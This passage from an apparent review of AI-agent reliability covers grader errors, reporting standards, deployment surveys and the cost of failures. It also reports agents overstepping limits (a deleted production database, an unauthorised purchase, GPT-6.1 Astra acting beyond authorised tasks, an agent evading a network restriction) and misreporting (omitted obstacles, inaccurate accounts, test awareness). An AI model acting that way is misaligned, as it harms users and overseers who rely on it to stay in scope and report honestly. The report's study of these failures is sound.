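|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

In the original harness, better grading doesn't help distinguish the models because their submissions are identical. In the revised harness, the original grader gives Llama-3.3-70B more than half marks for records that are all wrong, and deducts nearly a quarter of the marks for GPT-5's perfect work. The scores distinguish the models correctly only when both the harness and the grader are fixed.

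The original grader also produced a false finding in the team's own research. Zhang and colleagues had publicly committed to testing whether faults that grew worse during a run did more harm than constant ones. With the original grader, GPT-5's scores under the two kinds of fault differed by a small but statistically significant 0.011. The difference disappeared when they checked the same runs against the correct records.

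After the test was repaired, some instability could be traced to the agent itself. GPT-4o's average over five ComtradeBench tasks was 0.805, the fifth highest of eight models, but its worst run scored 0. In 30 further runs of the task with duplicates, it sometimes began by asking for page 0 of the records, which did not exist. It succeeded in all 14 runs in which it tried a different page number and failed in the other 16.

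τ-bench's grader showed no such fault when tested with deliberately corrupted runs, which it rejected. Changing only the harness moved one model's average on τ-bench by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. Each task was run once, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### A minimum reporting standard

Mustahsan and colleagues propose that every evaluation publish a card with the version of the test, the model and its settings, the number of runs, the average with its interval, the scoring rules and any known limitations. A reliability-performance plot needs some further information. At a minimum, its authors should:

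- identify the model version, harness, settings, provider and test dates for every point
- give the number of tasks and of runs per task, and publish the result of every run so that readers can recalculate the measures
- define both axes and any success threshold, and say whether they chose them before seeing the scores
- explain how they scored failed runs, and count the runs they excluded or repeated, with the reason for each
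- show an interval for both coordinates, and state whether it applies only to the tasks in the test or to new tasks as well
- compare neighbouring points by their differences on the same tasks, and give each configuration's probability of being on the frontier
- grade some unchanged outputs more than once, and check the grader on work that they know to be right or wrong
- test the configuration they recommend again on new runs, and preferably on new tasks, before reporting its score

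## Deployment: field evidence and the choice of an agent

A benchmark records every run, so an evaluator can calculate how often an agent fails. Organisations that deploy agents rarely publish such records, so public evidence about reliability in use comes mainly from developer surveys, press reports of failures and companies' accounts of their release decisions.

### What developers of deployed agents report

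For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Most of their findings cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

In the survey, 38% of respondents chose "core technical performance" as the top priority in development, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Core technical performance combines reliability with robustness and scalability, so the survey doesn't show how many put reliability alone first.

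The teams cope mainly by restricting what their agents can do. Of 60 respondents, 68% had an agent that takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% had one that takes fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a workflow its developers had fixed in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another investigates software faults with read-only access, so it can write a bug report for an engineer but can't change the live system.

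Human review is also common. Of 31 respondents, 74% had people check the agent's output and 52% used a language model as a judge. The paper's summary describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only how many used human evaluation at all. Every interviewed team with an automated judge also had people check the cases where the judge had low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

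The study shows how teams work around unreliability, but nobody counted failures or repeated tasks to measure how unreliable the agents are. The teams also gave other reasons for limiting the number of steps, including response time. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and events, and they selected systems that had reached users, so agents that developers abandoned as too unreliable are missing. The data are at least a year old. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and developers may have loosened the limits since then.

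### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Rabanser and colleagues cite three well-known failures as evidence of a gap between test results and real use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, and an incident report gives neither. One deleted database in 1,000 sessions would be alarming, while one in 10 million might compare well with human programmers. The number of failures is uncertain too, because the press covers dramatic cases and unnoticed failures go unreported. In Thinkingbox, about two-thirds of the failed runs looked normal from the conversation and the last tool response. Reported incidents could also increase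 just because more people use agents.

For this reason, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use incidents to classify the causes of failure but not to calculate rates. They want incident registers to publish a measure of use as well, such as the number of deployed systems, hours of work or tool calls.

An incident also doesn't show that an agent is unstable. Rabanser and colleagues write that in all three cases, agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments "failed unreliably". But a chatbot that gives the same illegal advice every time is consistent. Someone would have to ask it the same question repeatedly to find out whether its answers vary.

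Incidents show what an agent can do with its permissions. That may be all an owner needs to know, since the owner doesn't need a failure rate to decide that a coding assistant shouldn't be able to delete a production database.

### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it also described its actions inaccurately.

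The same model had become better at completing complex tasks, and in particular was less likely to stop before finishing, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The two aims conflict because some obstacles are limits that the user wants the agent to respect.

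This looks like a trade-off between performance and reliability in the broad sense, which includes limits on harm. It is weak evidence about run-to-run stability, because a model that exceeded its authority on every run would be consistent. The press accounts also don't include failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. By the time the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra became public in late September, the company had paused training of its most capable systems because an agent had got round a network restriction. It resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

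OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The blogger thezvi quotes its main finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

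The release suggests that OpenAI could improve performance without a general decline in those tests. But inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and a version of that fault remains. OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't show whether the new models report more accurately than GPT-6.1 Astra did. A user who relies on the agent's own account to decide whether to redo a job will miss any problems the account leaves out.

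GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate its reliability in ordinary use, and repeating the test will not correct this.

### Putting a price on failure

A reliability-performance plot can rule out dominated agents, but choosing among the rest requires an estimate of what a failure costs. Suppose a score of 80 is worth 80 points to the user, and a failed run does a further L points of harm beyond the score it loses. An agent with a mean score of m and a success rate of s then has an expected value per run of

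V = m − (1 − s)L

For the invented agents, B has a mean of 76.9 and never failed, and C has a mean of 80 and failed on two of its ten runs. B is therefore worth 76.9 points and C is worth 80 − 0.2L. The two are equal when

80 − 0.2L = 76.9, so L = 15.5

C is the better choice only if a failed run does less than 15.5 points of harm, L, beyond its lost score. C is worth 70 points if L is 50 and 60 points if L is 100. The dominated agent A is worth 55.5 − 0.4L, which is less than either of the other two agents is worth at any L.

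The calculation has to use the mean, even if the plot shows the median. C's median is 23 points higher than B's, but its mean is only 3.1 points higher. If the formula used medians, C would look better for any harm up to 115 points, more than seven times the correct figure.

On a plot of success rate (vertical) against mean score (horizontal), agents of equal value lie on a straight line with a slope of −1/L. At L = 15.5, B and C lie on the same line. A larger L makes the line flatter, so the same gain in success rate offsets a larger loss in mean score.

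The answer assumes that a result's score measures its value. If all results above 70 marks are equally useful, B is better however serious a failure is, because it always scores above 70. If only a perfect result is useful, B is worthless, since its best run scored 80.

Ten runs are also too few to estimate the break-even point reliably. If B's true failure rate is one run in 20, with a score of 0 on each failure, its mean falls to about 73 and the break-even harm rises from 15.5 to about 46 points. If C instead fails on 30% of runs, its mean is 70, and B is better even when a failure does no further harm. Either failure rate could easily have produced the observed results, so a user with a close decision needs more runs before refining the estimate of L.

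### Retries and imperfect checks

C becomes much more attractive if someone can detect a failed run and undo its effects. It succeeds on 80% of first attempts, and a retry rescues 80% of the remaining 20%, which gives a success rate of

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

Unnoticed failures accumulate. If an agent succeeds at 80% of jobs, the chance that ten in a row all succeed is 0.8^10, or about 11%. This matters most when each job builds on the one before, because a single unnoticed failure can spoil all the later ones.

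Both calculations assume that runs are independent, meaning that failing once does not change the chance of passing the next attempt. Real agents, however, tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra averaged 62.5%, but after failing a task it passed another attempt only about 23% of the time. One retry would therefore raise its success rate to about 71%, compared with 86% if its runs were independent.

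Using a second agent may not solve the problem. Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together. Two agents that each fail on 20% of jobs will both fail on 4% of jobs if their failures are independent, and on 20% if their failures always coincide. Having one agent check another's work has the same weakness, because the checker may share the mistake.

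Human checkers make mistakes too. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares methods for judging whether commercially deployed agents completed their tasks. For one agent, human reviewers working alone were right in 67.9% of cases, an automated judge in 75.6%, and a workflow combining the two in 82.1%. The study gives no confidence intervals, and the percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 78 cases, so the ranking is uncertain.

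The published precision and recall imply how often each method approved a failure or rejected good work. The last column of the table applies those error rates to C. It assumes that the user keeps an approved first run and replaces a rejected one with a second, unchecked run.

| Check on the first run | Failures approved | Good runs rejected | C's success rate after one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 0% | 0% | 96% |
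| Human reviewer | 35% | 27% | 86% |
| Automated judge | 13% | 46% | 86% |
| Both combined | 15% | 23% | 90% |

With these checkers, a retry brings about 40% to 60% of the improvement it would bring with a perfect one. They approve some failures, which then reach the user, and reject some good runs, which gives C another chance to fail. The checkers' error rates come from a different agent and would vary with the work, but the example shows why the 96% figure is a best case. Checks are more dependable for code, which developers can compile and test automatically. By contrast, Pan and colleagues found that the team behind the insurance agent might learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

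### The case for using an unstable agent under review

An agent doesn't have to be stable to save work. Suppose a person could do a job alone at cost h, and checking the agent's attempt costs r. If the person redoes every failed job, the agent saves money when

r + (1 − p)h < h, so r < p × h

where p is the agent's success rate. This leaves out the cost of running the agent and assumes that the checker catches every failure. Under those conditions, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time is worth using if checking takes less than 60% of the effort of doing the job. Reading a proposed code change and running its tests often takes far less than that. Verifying a legal argument might take nearly as long as writing one.

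Rabanser and colleagues credit human review for the wide adoption of coding assistants. They add in their essay that variation can be desirable, because a creative-writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be useless.

Many deployed systems also have time for another attempt. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of respondents could accept a response time of minutes or longer. Interviewed teams said the cost of running a model was negligible compared with that of the experts whose work it supported.

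The cost per success varies far more between agents than the success rate does. Koc and colleagues estimated the cost of each ShellBench attempt from the tokens it used and the providers' list prices. Dividing that cost by the success rate gives the cost per success.

| | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Runs that broke a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | $0.19 | $0.31 | 9.7% |
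| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | $0.83 | $1.34 | 12.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | $1.10 | $1.76 | 9.4% |

A hundred attempts with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $91 more than a hundred with GPT-6.1 Sol and produce about one more success. In the OpenClaw harness, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded more often and cost $0.52 per success, compared with $3.11 for GPT-6 Astra. Across ten models, the average attempt cost $0.29 in the Pi harness and $0.53 in OpenClaw, although success rates were almost identical.

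These are rough estimates. The researchers had to guess which tokens the provider would have discounted because it had processed them before. They also left out the cost of grading, and a user who has to review the work will usually pay much more for that than for tokens. If each review costs $10, the cost per success is about $16.60 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $17.80 for GPT-6 Astra, so a sixfold difference shrinks to 7%. GPT-6 Astra's extra percentage point would pay for itself only if a review cost more than about $50. Even then, a one-point difference might be due to chance.

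The comparison would change for two agents with substantially different success rates, because every failed attempt requires a review. The agent that succeeds more often is therefore the better choice when reviews are expensive, and the one that costs least to rerun is better when cheap automatic checks are available. A predictable agent also needs fewer reviews if it fails on recognisable tasks.

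### A separate limit for severe failures

Averaging the harm from failures can hide a risk that would ruin the user. Suppose one in 1,000 of C's runs deletes the customer's records, causing 2,000 points of harm, and its other failures do no harm beyond the lost score. The deletions subtract an average of two points per run, which leaves C at 78 points, still ahead of B. But the chance of at least one deletion in 1,000 runs is 63%. A business that would have to close after losing its records shouldn't accept that risk for an average gain of 1.1 points.

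A small test would also probably miss the problem, because there is a 99% chance that none of ten runs would include a deletion. The expected-value formula would then leave out the loss from deletions.

The user can instead set a maximum probability for severe failures, exclude any agent that testing hasn't shown to be within that limit, and compare the expected values of the rest. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for the same reason. The most common violations they recorded on τ-bench were incorrect charges and refunds. Many of those can be fixed, but a disclosure of private data may not be.

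Removing an agent's ability to cause harm is often easier than proving that it rarely causes harm. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave agents the same access rights as the user they were working for, or made them work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. Fixed rules checked each change made in the sandbox before it reached the real system. These limits let a user tolerate a much less stable agent.

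### How reliable an unsupervised agent has to be

A reviewer stops some of an agent's failures from taking effect, so an agent working without one needs a higher success rate to keep the damage equally low. If an organisation can accept failures on 1% of jobs, an unsupervised agent must succeed on 99% of them. If a reviewer catches 65% of failures, as the human reviewers in the business study did, the agent still needs a success rate of about 97%. With the combined workflow, which caught about 85%, it needs about 93%. Review therefore lowers the required success rate, but by less than an organisation might expect if it assumes that people catch nearly every failure.

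The accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% that Rabanser and colleagues suggest for high-stakes autonomous work is a judgement, and they don't derive it. A simple model shows what it implies. If a success is worth v and a failure does harm H, using the agent is better than leaving the job undone when

pv > (1 − p)H, so p > H / (H + v)

A requirement of 99.9% implies that a failure does about 1,000 times as much harm as a success does good, and a requirement of 99.999% implies about 100,000 times as much. Those ratios are plausible for an agent that controls an industrial plant, one of the paper's examples. They are far too high for an agent that sorts newsletters, even if nobody supervises it.

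The number of jobs also matters. At 1,000 jobs a day, an agent with a success rate of 99.9% fails about once a day, and one with 99.999% fails about once every 100 days.

Current tests are too small to establish such rates. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, an evaluator needs nearly 3,000 independent runs without a failure. For 99.999%, the evaluator needs nearly 300,000. Thinkingbox, one of the larger repeated tests, ran each model 10,140 times, but on only 507 tasks. An organisation could collect enough runs from ordinary use, but only if it can detect the failures.

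Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a sandboxed trial to real work. They don't propose universal figures, because the important measures vary with the job. A customer-service agent might need set levels of consistency and predictability, while an agent that writes code might face stricter limits on destructive actions. They also recommend that organisations report and investigate failures, as airlines do. They warn that developers may tune agents to the measures without fixing the underlying faults, so passing the thresholds isn't enough to justify deployment.

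They advise developers to treat reliability as a design goal in its own right. One idea, which they call speculative, is an agent that explores different strategies during development but follows a single consistent plan once deployed. The plan would resemble the fixed workflows that most of the interviewed teams already use, except that the agent would find it itself.

The EU's AI Act will also make consistency a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify whether a steady average is enough if individual results vary from run to run. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the requirements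 for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

A system's performance is hard to maintain because its parts keep changing. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that a reliability claim applies only to the exact configuration tested, so a new model, prompt or tool means testing the affected parts again. One team interviewed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues kept older models running alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break an existing workflow.
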